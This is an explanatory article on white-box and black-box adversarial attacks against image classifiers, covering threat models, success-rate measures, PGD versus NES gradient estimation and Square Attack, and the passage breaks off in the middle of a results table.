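# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers: how often they succeed in input space and in feature space

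## White-box and black-box attacks, and how their success is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, the alteration is typically faint noise. A person still sees a dog in the photograph, but the classifier labels it as some other object. Research on such inputs goes back at least to 2004, when it dealt with spam filters. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two groups independently showed in 2013 that an attacker can find adversarial examples effectively by using a model's gradients, which measure how each input value affects the model's error.

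That calculation requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them can carry out a white-box attack. Most people who might want to fool a deployed classifier don't have its weights. They are limited to black-box attacks, in which they send the classifier images and read its outputs, or develop the attack on another model. A white-box attacker would probably succeed more often, but how much more often depends on the classifier, how many images the attacker may send, what kind of change the attacker may make, and what researchers count as a success.

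### The attack as a search

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three brightness values per pixel, here scaled from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list x of 150,528 values. The classifier is a function f that turns this list into one score per class, usually a probability, and its prediction is the class with the highest score. ImageNet, a photo collection used in many experiments, has 1,000 classes.

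An attack begins with an image x whose true label is y, and looks for another image x′ such that

f(x′) gives its highest score to a class other than y, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The left side of the inequality measures the size of the change, and ε (epsilon), the perturbation bound, is the largest size allowed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of attack. Some fix ε and raise the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. The loss is a number that grows as the probability the model gives to the right label falls. Others look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Both problems are usually too hard to solve exactly, so attacks search for approximate solutions, and a failed attack does not show that no successful change exists.

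Researchers mostly measure the size of the change with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A common L∞ bound on ImageNet is ε = 4/255, which means that all 150,528 brightness values may change at once, but each by at most 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two bounds allow different kinds of change. An L∞ attack that changes every value by the full 4/255 has an L2 norm of about 6.1, so it would exceed an L2 bound of 3. An attack that turns three black pixels white meets that L2 bound but exceeds the L∞ bound.

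A bound also has to be small enough that the picture can still be classified. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an L∞ bound of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey one, so no classifier can do better than guess. They concede that norm bounds match real threats poorly, since someone trying to get a picture past a content filter need not stay within 4/255. But they argue that the bounds are well defined, and that a model which fails under small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

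An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which Dong and colleagues draw at random for each image. The targeted task is harder in theory, although Carlini and colleagues note that trying every wrong class in turn sometimes beats a single untargeted run. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, trained 192 networks on three image collections at four resolutions. They found that forcing a specific label took only modestly more distortion than forcing any wrong one, and that the difference shrank as resolution rose. They used gradient attacks, so the result may not carry over to an attacker who must reach the target class by trial and error.

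### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel. NIST's definition also includes the training data and knowledge of any defences. Few real attackers have this much access, and researchers study the white-box case mainly to learn how a model performs against the worst possible adversary.

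In a score-based attack, the attacker can see the model's class probabilities but not its weights. The attacker sends the model an image, changes it slightly, sends it again and checks whether the probability of the correct label has dropped. Each response gives a little information about the gradient, which a white-box attacker could compute directly.

A decision-based attack has less information to work with, because the victim model returns only its top label. Nearly all small changes to an image leave that label unchanged, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them. These attacks therefore tend to start from an image that the victim already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. In *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 59 black-box methods, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) define the task this way, as minimising the distance to the original subject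 to the label staying wrong.

Both kinds of attacker work within a query budget, the maximum number of images they may send to the victim model for each image they attack. Services charge for queries and limit their rate, and many near-identical images may raise suspicion. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that white-box gradient attacks at a bound of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while it was not unusual for black-box attacks to need over 100,000 queries. In 2025 NIST described recent black-box attacks that typically need fewer than 1,000.

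Commercial services often return scores for only a few likely classes, which is more than a label alone but less than a full set of scores. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorted 164 published black-box attacks by their assumptions about the attacker and found only one designed for this case. Much of the evidence on black-box attacks therefore comes from classifiers that reveal either more or less than a typical online service does.

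A transfer attack needs no queries. The attacker computes gradients on their own surrogate model and submits the finished image to the victim. This often works, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between classes. Transfer attacks don't quite fit on a single scale of access, though lists of access levels tend to put them last, as the most restricted. Dong and colleagues assume that the transfer attacker has the victim's training data, which a query attacker doesn't need. Suya and colleagues report that transfer attacks succeed less often when the surrogate's training data overlap little with the victim's. An attacker with a close copy of the victim and no queries may well be better off than one with fifty labels from the victim and no copy. Some attacks combine the two approaches, using a surrogate to decide which queries to send.

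A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, because an attacker who has the model's weights can ignore them. Carlini and colleagues conclude that white-box attacks should always do at least as well on the same task. If a black-box attack does better in an experiment, the white-box attack was probably weaker than it could have been, often because of gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial images exist nearby.

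An attack's success also depends on how the model was trained. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it and adds the resulting images, with their correct labels, to the training data, so that the model learns to resist such attacks. NIST counts this among the few defences that have remained effective, though it requires a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

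### Three meanings of "feature-space attack"

In all the attacks above, the attacker works in input space, changing pixels and measuring the change in pixels. Many papers instead describe attacks in feature space or latent space, but they do not all use these terms in the same way. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, groups three different methods under one heading: one generates images from latent features, another aligns an image's features with those of a target class, and a third perturbs features and then reconstructs inputs for use in training. Comparing success rates requires distinguishing these methods.

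The classifier f can be written as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g is the layers up to some intermediate point and h is the remaining layers. The outputs g(x) are the intermediate features, or activations.

(a) An experimenter can change the activations directly and compute h(g(x) + η) for some small η. This tests how sensitive the later layers are. It has no black-box version, because an outsider cannot change the activations inside a running model. It also produces no image, and there may be no image whose activations equal g(x) + η. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) starts from this obstacle.

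(b) An attacker can change the pixels to move the activations. In a well-known 2015 attack by Sabour and colleagues, described in *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017), the attacker alters a source image until its activations at some hidden layer resemble those of a target image, while the picture still looks like the source. The attacker minimises ‖g(x′) − g(x_t)‖, where g is the network up to that layer, x′ is the altered image and x_t is the target, and keeps x′ near the source x. The result is an ordinary image that can stay within a standard pixel bound. The attack is white-box if g comes from the victim model and a transfer attack if g comes from a surrogate. Suya and colleagues list many transfer attacks of this type, which are based on the idea that intermediate features are more alike across models than final outputs are.

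(c) An attacker can also use a separate network, a decoder or image generator D that turns a code z into an image, and submit D(z + η), where η is the change to the code. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* trains such a decoder and perturbs the mean and variance of inner activations, which roughly control an image's style but not its content. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) makes the change later, in the decoder's middle layers, because even small changes close to the code can alter what the whole image shows. The method works only on images that the decoder can represent.

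Approaches (b) and (c) both produce an image that an attacker can submit to a model, so both can be used to compare white-box and black-box access. They differ in whether they limit how much the pixels can change, which affects success rates considerably.

### Counting successes

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and still classifies 300 of them correctly after an attack. Its robust accuracy, the share of all test images it classifies correctly under attack, is 30%. The attack success rate, the share of the 800 originally correct images that the model misclassifies after the attack, is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. The total error under attack is 70%, which includes the 200 images the model misclassified before the attack.

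Each of these figures is correct, and papers differ in which they report. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues count success only over images that the model first classified correctly, and give the formula that links the two main measures:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate),

which in the example is 0.80 × 0.375 = 0.30. Dong and colleagues do the same for untargeted attacks but divide by all images when the attack is targeted. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, define success as the share of all images whose predicted label changes, whether or not it was right before. For the model above that could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how many of the 200 already misclassified images move from one wrong label to another.

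Their figures show that robust accuracy and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. In their study, a small adversarially trained network, ResNet-18, has a robust accuracy of 25.32%, and the white-box attack behind that ranking has a success rate of 50.53%. If the success rate were simply 100% minus robust accuracy, it would be about 75%. Under their definition, the missing 24 points are images that the network misclassified before the attack and gave the same wrong label afterwards. If they had counted only correctly classified images, the same two numbers would imply a clean accuracy of about 51%.

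The choice of measure changes how large the gap between two attacks appears. Suppose the attack in the example was white-box, and that after a black-box attack on the same model and images, the model still classifies 500 images correctly.

| Measure | White-box attack | Black-box attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy (of 1,000 images) | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Success rate (of the 800 first classified correctly) | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
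| Total error (of 1,000 images) | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The white-box attack looks 1.7 times as effective as the black-box attack by success rate, and 1.4 times as effective by total error. Both measures rank the two attacks in the same order when the attacks target the same model, but they can rank two models differently. For example, suppose a second model classifies 600 images correctly without an attack and 270 under the white-box attack. The attack succeeds less often against this model (55%) than against the first, which makes the second model seem more robust, but its robust accuracy is also lower (27%).

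*RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for defended models, defines robust accuracy more strictly, as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change within the bound. No attack tries every change, so running one gives only an upper limit on this share. A better search might find adversarial versions of some surviving images. In the example, the black-box result therefore doesn't show that the model has 50% robustness against outsiders. At least 200 of the 500 images that survive the black-box attack have adversarial versions within the bound that the search missed, and a larger query budget might find some of them.

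Attacks that minimise distance have to be measured differently, because any attack can reach 100% success if distortion is unlimited, for example by replacing the image with one from another class. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distortion of an unbounded attack rather than its success rate. Dong and colleagues instead apply a cut-off afterwards. When the smallest change an attack finds is larger than ε, they treat the image as if the attack had left it unchanged. This lets them compare a decision-based attack that started from a completely different image with a gradient attack at the same bound.

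### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure how much an attacker gains from greater access, an experiment should vary only the access and keep the target model, the images, the norm and bound, and the attacker's goal the same. Published comparisons often don't do this. Suya and colleagues found papers that compared new attacks with older ones that used less information. In one case, they gave the older attack the same surrogate models as the newer one, and the claimed improvement disappeared.

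Even a properly matched comparison holds only for the settings chosen. Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences looks stronger can depend on the perturbation bound or the number of attack steps, so they plot accuracy against both. For query attacks, the success rate should be reported with the query budget. Zheng and colleagues also report the average and median number of queries.

Chance also affects the measured success rates, because many of these experiments use about 1,000 images. A success rate of 62.5% over 800 images has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one attack is better, although running both attacks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Zheng and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and judged one such set varied enough to give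 reliable results.

Attacks that decode images from a latent code without a pixel bound cannot be compared on equal terms with attacks that have one. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, search the codes of an image generator using the victim's probabilities. With 720 queries per image, they lower the average accuracy of eleven victims to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest transfer attack they tested. These two results are comparable because the transfer attack also has no norm bound, and the comparison includes a measure of image quality, on which the query attack also does better. The 12.1% does not show that the latent attack is stronger than one limited to 4/255, because Chen and colleagues limit each step only in the code, where a small step can change thousands of pixels by far more than 4/255.

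Counting x′ as a success also assumes that its correct label is still y. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example, which require the model's prediction to differ from its prediction on the original, from the original's true label, or from the altered image's true label. For small pixel changes and an accurate model, the three nearly coincide, because faint noise does not turn a dog into a cat. A generator can turn a dog into a cat, and a classifier that then predicts "cat" is correct, so a person has to check the images. One remedy is to measure the pixel distance between each decoded image and the original and count everything beyond ε as a failure. Another is to force the image back inside the bound before submitting it, as an earlier attack called AdvFlow does, according to Chen and colleagues. The attack's success rate can then be compared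 with that of a pixel attack that uses the same norm and ε.

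## Computing the gradient or estimating it from queries: PGD and NES

An experimenter can measure how much access to a model's weights helps an attacker by running the same attack twice, first with a gradient computed from the weights and then with one estimated from the model's scores. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard white-box attack, and a similar score-based attack estimates the gradient using natural evolution strategies (NES). Both attacks increase the same loss within the same bound, using the same kind of step, so any difference in their success rates comes from the accuracy of the gradient or the number of steps the attacker can take.

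### Stepping along a known gradient

Close to an image x, the loss L behaves almost like a flat slope. If G is its gradient at x, with one entry for each of the d brightness values, then a small change δ gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + G₁δ₁ + G₂δ₂ + … + G_dδ_d.

Under an L∞ bound, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. Every term in the sum is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as Gᵢ. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack in a single step:

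x′ = x + ε · sign(G).

The flat-slope approximation gets worse with distance, so one full-size jump can miss an adversarial example that a more careful search would find. PGD takes shorter steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

next x = Π(current x + α · sign(G)).

The projection Π replaces the image with the nearest one within the bound. For L∞, it clips each value separately. With ε = 4/255, or about 0.016, a value that started at 0.500 and has moved to 0.520 returns to 0.516. Under an L2 bound, the attacker steps along G itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change to length ε if it is longer. FGSM is PGD with a single L∞ step and α = ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker moves the image to raise the probability of the target class.

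A white-box attacker gets all d entries of G from one forward and one backward pass through the network. That typically takes about as much computation as three ordinary predictions, however many pixels the image has.

### Estimating the same gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only scores can measure the slope one brightness value at a time, by raising that value slightly and checking how much the loss changes. This method, called finite differences, needs one query per value plus one for the unchanged image, as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry point out in *Prior Convictions* (2018). For Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, a single step needs 268,204 queries. Measuring each slope from both sides is more accurate but takes 536,406 queries.

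Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used NES instead, which changes all the values at once. The attacker draws a vector u of d random numbers from a normal distribution, adds a faint copy of it to the image, subtracts the same copy from the image, and compares the two losses. After n such pairs, the estimate is

Ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ,

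where σ sets how faint the noise is. Each difference, divided by 2σ, is roughly the slope of the loss along uᵢ. Directions along which the loss rises therefore enter the average with a positive weight, and directions along which it falls enter with a negative one. In expectation, Ĝ equals the gradient of the loss averaged over small random changes around x.

The unpaired version has the same expectation but is much noisier. Each L(x + σu) consists almost entirely of L(x), which contains no information about direction, and dividing by a σ of 0.001 multiplies that term by 1,000. Subtracting the loss at the mirrored point, L(x − σu), cancels L(x).

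The attacker then puts sign(Ĝ) into the PGD step in place of sign(G). For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, where d = 196,608, one step costs the following:

| Source of the gradient | Queries to the victim per step | Typical cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's weights (PGD) | none | 1 |
| Finite differences, one-sided | 196,609 | close to 1 |
| Finite differences, two-sided | 393,216 | close to 1 |
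| NES, 100 pairs | 200 | 0.023 |

The cosine measures how well two vectors line up. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

### Why the number of pixels matters

The value of 0.023 follows from a short calculation. Suppose the attacker measures the slope exactly along n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another. Each measurement gives G·uᵢ, the component of the gradient along uᵢ, and the estimate combines these components:

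Ĝ = (G·u₁)u₁ + … + (G·uₙ)uₙ.

Because the directions are at right angles, G·Ĝ and ‖Ĝ‖² both equal the sum of the squares (G·uᵢ)². The squared cosine is therefore

cos² = (G·Ĝ)² / (‖G‖² · ‖Ĝ‖²) = Σ(G·uᵢ)² / ‖G‖².

With n = d, the directions would span the whole space and the sum would equal ‖G‖². Since the directions are random, each one accounts for the same share on average, ‖G‖²/d, and so

E[cos²] = n/d.

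With n = 100 and d = 196,608, the expected squared cosine is about 0.00051, so the cosine is about 0.023. The cosine varies by only around 7% from one draw to the next. To first order, a step of fixed length raises the loss in proportion to the cosine, so a step along the estimate raises it about 1/44 as much as a step along the true gradient. The ratio is about the same for sign steps if the gradient's entries are roughly normally distributed.

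Taking more steps only partly makes up for this. If the gradient stayed constant, 44 estimated steps, using 8,800 queries, would raise the loss about as much as one true step. But they would also move the image almost seven times as far, because nearly all of each step is at right angles to the gradient. Better estimates also need many more queries, since doubling the cosine takes four times as many directions. A cosine of one half would take 49,152 directions.

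NES draws its random directions independently, so in this many dimensions they are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Ilyas and colleagues prove in *Prior Convictions* that, when n is much smaller than d, NES does almost as well as the least-squares estimate from the same measurements. They also show that least squares has the smallest possible error for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. To do much better than n/d, an attacker has to know something about what gradients usually look like.

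An L∞ attacker needs only the signs of the gradient, which might take fewer queries to find than the gradient itself. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) considers an idealised source that returns the number of wrong signs in a guess. Recovering every sign would take on the order of d/log₂(d + 1) queries, or about 11,200 for the 256-by-256 image if constant factors are ignored. Real classifiers don't provide this count, so the paper's attack, SignHunter, uses changes in the loss instead. SignHunter performs best among the methods that Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimators.

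### How much accuracy an attack needs

Fooling an undefended classifier takes far less gradient accuracy than a white-box attacker has, so an attack can work even with a cosine of 0.023. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues ran FGSM with deliberately damaged gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 0.05, about 13/255. They kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient values and assigned the other signs at random. More than 60% of the images were still misclassified. About half of the random signs were right by chance, so around 60% of all signs were correct, but the expected first-order increase in loss was only a fifth of full FGSM's.

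By the n/d rule, a single estimate needs about 10,700 directions on Inception-v3 to reach a cosine of 0.2, and so a fifth of the gain. The attacker can spread those directions over several steps, though. Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps of an NES attack typically have a cosine of about 0.9 with each other, so many poor estimates add up to something like one better estimate.

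Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, had earlier used queries to estimate the whole gradient by two-sided finite differences. They attacked four undefended networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each) and three trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 values each). With repeated steps, their untargeted attack reached 100% success on all seven, within bounds of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. This rate counts every tested image that ends up with a wrong label, including any misclassified before the attack. On the two networks for which they plotted success against ε, the single-step version had almost the same success rate as white-box FGSM.

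That near-equality is unsurprising, because the attacker's estimate of the gradient was nearly exact. Estimating it took 62,720 queries per digit over 40 steps and 61,440 per photograph over 10 steps. Ten steps of the same method against Inception-v3 on ImageNet would take more than 5 million queries per image.

In the same experiments, when Bhagoji and colleagues estimated the gradient from the probability of the correct class, the attack succeeded only 62% and 46% of the time on the two larger CIFAR-10 networks. Changing one pixel often produced no measurable change in that probability. They reached 100% by using the difference between the scores of the two most likely classes before conversion to probabilities. An attacker can recover this difference from the logarithms of the probabilities, though this is harder if the service rounds them.

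Changing random groups of eight values together reduced the number of queries to about 8,000. The repeated-step attack still succeeded on 98.4% of digits for one MNIST network and on 99% of photographs for one CIFAR-10 network, though the CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 100 images. The single-step attack's success rate on the MNIST network fell much more, from 92.9% to 61.5%. By the n/d rule, measuring one direction for every eight values gives an estimate with a cosine of about 0.35 to the true gradient, which is evidently enough over 40 steps but often not in one.

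NES made the attack workable on ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images, random target classes and ε = 0.05, and succeeded on 99.2% with a median of 11,550 queries. They set the NES population, the number of noisy images per estimate, to 50, but their text and pseudocode are inconsistent about whether this means 25 pairs or 50. Each step therefore took 50 or 100 queries, and a median attack took roughly 230 or 115 steps, respectively. When the attacker could see only the top label and its probability, the success rate was 93.6% and the median was 49,624 queries. With only the label, the success rate was 90% on a smaller set of 100 images, and the median was about 2.7 million queries.

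The 99.2% success rate also depends on a generous query budget of up to a million queries per image. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave NES only 10,000 queries on the same architecture. It failed on 22.2% of images under an L∞ bound and 34.4% under an L2 bound, even though the attacks were untargeted and therefore easier. Successful L∞ attacks used 1,735 queries on average, so images evidently differ a great deal in how hard they are to attack.

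### BlackboxBench and the images that resist attack

BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues (journal version 2025), lets researchers examine these differences across 29 query attacks (16 score-based and 13 decision-based) and 30 transfer attacks. Attacks of the same type share all their code except the part specific to each method, so one attack is less likely to beat another because of an unrelated programming choice.

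Zheng and colleagues test each attack in four settings, targeted and untargeted, each under L∞ and L2 bounds. For query attacks on ImageNet, they use 1,000 images, one per class, and eight victim models, three of them adversarially trained. For transfer attacks, they use a separate set of 1,000 images, five surrogate models and 17 victim models, three of them adversarially trained. With similar tests on CIFAR-10, the total is 14,950 evaluations.

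For query attacks, the success rate covers only images the victim classified correctly before the attack, and the average and median query counts cover only successful attacks. An attack that fails on every difficult image can therefore appear to need few queries. The benchmark has no general ranking of white-box attacks and no table of success rates for PGD and NES on the same images.

NES is also weak compared with current score-based attacks. When Zheng and colleagues raised the bound to 32/255, eight times the common ImageNet bound, NES succeeded on 79% of images, while every other score-based attack they tested reached 100%. Comparing PGD with NES shows what an attacker loses by estimating the gradient with little prior knowledge, but it overstates the gap between white-box attacks and the best black-box ones.

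Zheng and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with all the query attacks and ranked the images by the number of queries needed. Some images withstood every attack or required many queries from each. Plots of the classifier's predictions around selected images suggest that this depends on distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. The hard images lay far from it, while the easy ones lay close to it, often with several other classes nearby.

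These plots are two-dimensional slices through a space of about 150,000 dimensions, so they can miss a nearby boundary in another direction. Still, the explanation agrees with the n/d rule. If the attacker always uses the full bound, the gain in loss grows with the cosine, which grows with the square root of the number of directions measured. An image that needs twice the rise in loss therefore takes about four times as many queries, while a white-box attacker moving along the true gradient needs only about twice as many steps. Distance from the boundary makes both attacks harder, but the number of queries grows faster than the number of white-box steps, so more black-box attacks fail under a fixed query budget.

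Zheng and colleagues also traced the paths of targeted L∞ PGD and NES attacks on ResNet-50 for an easy, a medium and a hard image. The NES paths are smooth, while the PGD paths loop and cross themselves, especially near the decision boundary. Zheng and colleagues conclude that NES moves in stable but imprecise directions, while PGD moves in accurate directions but must keep correcting for its fixed step size.

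This is weak evidence. The paths are plotted with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two by keeping neighbouring points together. It does not reliably preserve distances or angles, so a loop in the plot may not be a loop in pixel space. Three images are also too few to show how the paths usually differ. The n/d calculation and the query counts explain PGD's advantage better than the shapes of these paths do.

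### Searching only coarse patterns

The n/d rule assumes that the gradient could point anywhere, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images into square tiles and replaced the values in each tile with their average. The averaged gradients still had a relatively high cosine similarity to the originals, even for large tiles. An attacker can therefore search for one number per tile and colour channel instead of one per pixel and channel, which divides the number of dimensions by k² for tiles k pixels wide.

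The earlier derivation shows how much this can help. Suppose the coarse patterns span m dimensions and contain a share s of the gradient's squared length. Then n random directions among them give

E[cos²] = s · n/m.

Tiles of 8 by 8 pixels reduce the 256-by-256 image from 196,608 dimensions to 3,072. If the tiles contained a quarter of the gradient's squared length (a value chosen only for illustration), 100 directions would give a cosine of about 0.09, four times as high as before. To match that in the full space, the attacker would need 16 times as many queries. In this example, no number of queries could raise the cosine above 0.5, because the estimate is restricted to the tiles.

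Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea in an attack that carries information over from one step to the next, since successive gradients are similar. On Inception-v3, with an L∞ bound and a limit of 10,000 queries, this attack failed 11.6% of the time, compared with 22.2% for plain NES. Adding tiles reduced the failure rate to 4.6% and the average number of queries per successful attack from 1,781 to 1,117.

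*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, a method that allows a cleaner test because it has so few parts. The attacker picks a direction from a fixed list, adds a small step along it to the image, and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise, the attacker tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, moves on to another direction. The list can contain single pixel values or low-frequency waves, which are patterns of light and dark that vary slowly across the image, without changing the rest of the attack.

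On ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the direction lowered the probability of the correct class for 98% of the low-frequency directions and 73% of the single-pixel directions. In untargeted attacks, the low-frequency version needed a median of 582 queries and the pixel version 944, with similar success rates of 97.8% and 98.6% on images that the network first classified correctly. In targeted attacks, the medians were 4,854 and 7,038 queries. The pixel version succeeded on all images and the low-frequency version on 96.5%, apparently because some images need fine detail that the smooth patterns don't contain.

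The low-frequency version lost its advantage on CIFAR-10, where Guo and colleagues report that it averaged 353 queries and the pixel version 322, both with 100% success. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they have little fine detail to leave out.

Shukla, Willmott and colleagues (2019), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization*, reduced the search much further. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all previous scores and uses it to choose the most promising next query. It works poorly in thousands of dimensions, so they searched small grids, such as 18 by 18 values for each of three colours, and enlarged each pattern to the full image size. With 200 queries per image and ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 74.16% of the images that ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack. NES succeeded on 15.20%, but it used 100 queries per step and so could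 take only two steps.

The attack's success may owe less to the statistical model than to the coarse patterns. The attack begins with five random patterns, and the median successful attack used only six queries, so half of the successes came almost as soon as the model had been fitted. Parsimonious, a competing attack that uses local search rather than gradient estimates, reached a success rate of 72.26% with the same budget, and it did better than Bayesian optimisation when Shukla and colleagues allowed more than 1,000 queries. Grids can also be too coarse. In a separate test on MNIST, a grid of nine values gave a lower success rate than grids with somewhat more values.

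In supplementary tests for BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues shrank the ImageNet images themselves and found that score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks all became less successful. This seems to conflict with the query savings from coarse searches. They argue that with fewer dimensions to move in, an image is further from the nearest decision boundary that the attacker can reach. Searching coarse patterns on a full-size image carries the same risk, which would explain why SimBA's low-frequency version fails on some images, but every pixel can still change by up to the L∞ bound, ε. Shrinking an image from 224 to 64 pixels across also reduces the largest possible L2 change at a fixed ε by a factor of 3.5. Because shrinking reduces both the number of directions to search and the size of the allowed change, this test cannot show how many queries a coarse search saves on a full-size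 image.

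## Random search against gradient attacks: Square Attack and misleading gradients

PGD computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and NES estimates it, so both do badly where following the gradient doesn't lead to a misclassified image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a score-based attack that ignores the gradient. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the scores toward a misclassification. On several defended networks it fooled far more images than PGD did, even though PGD used the weights.

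### One random square at a time

Square Attack lowers the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Once the margin loss is negative, the classifier is wrong. Under an L∞ bound, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Pick a square window at a random position.
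3. For each colour channel, pick +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to all of that channel's values in the window.
4. Project the result, by clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1.
5. Send the image to the victim. Keep the change if the margin loss fell, and otherwise undo it.
6. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

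The step of 2ε moves a value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Suppose ε is 0.05 and a value began at 0.50. If it is now 0.45, adding 0.10 takes it to 0.55. If it is already 0.55, adding 0.10 gives 0.65, and clipping returns it to 0.55. After the step, all of that channel's values in the window therefore differ from their original values by the full ε in the same direction, except where the original value is too close to black or white to move that far.

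The attacker starts with large squares, which make quick progress, and then shrinks them to refine the result. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares cover 5% of the area and are 50 pixels wide. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area eight times, first after 10 steps and last after 8,000, when the squares become three pixels wide.

Square Attack doesn't require a gradient. It compares the losses of two images that differ by up to 2ε across a whole patch and uses only which loss is lower, whereas NES has to measure tiny differences in loss.

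The squares still exploit the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients, which Ilyas and colleagues had found. Suppose the gradient has the same value g throughout one channel of a window h pixels wide. If all h² values move by 2ε in the same direction, the loss changes by about 2ε · h² · |g|. If each value moves in its own random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is only about 2ε · h · |g|. For a window 50 pixels wide, moving all the values in the same direction therefore has roughly 50 times the effect. Half of these large changes move the loss the wrong way, but the attacker discards each of them after one query.

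Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on an undefended ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels in independent directions took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one direction per colour channel reduced it to 73. Starting from random speckle of the same strength instead of stripes raised the average to 91.

### Results on undefended ImageNet models

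The main ImageNet test used 1,000 images, ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried a smaller bound, 4/255, which makes the changes invisible. Failure rates are based on images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and query counts include only successful attacks.

| Victim model | Failures at ε = 0.05 | Mean / median queries | Failures at ε = 4/255 | Mean / median queries |
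|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.3% | 197 / 24 | 5.4% | 1,013 / 391 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 / 11 | 0.3% | 652 / 213 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 / 1 | 0.5% | 424 / 115 |

The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images. SignHunter, the closest competitor, needed 129 queries on average for ResNet-50 and 471 for Inception-v3.

White-box access could hardly have improved on these success rates at ε = 0.05. Square Attack was weaker under an L2 bound of 5, where it failed on 7.1% of images for Inception-v3. In targeted L2 attacks on the same network, it failed on 33.5% of 200 images, compared with 24.5% for the gradient-estimating attack from *Prior Convictions*.

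### Networks on which it beat PGD

The largest reversals came from defended networks. One was an MNIST network adversarially trained against L∞ changes, which Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked under L2 bounds with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Others used clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, two defences that constrain the network's logits (its raw class scores before conversion to probabilities). For these, the limit was 20,000 queries. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

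| Network | Bound | PGD, one start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
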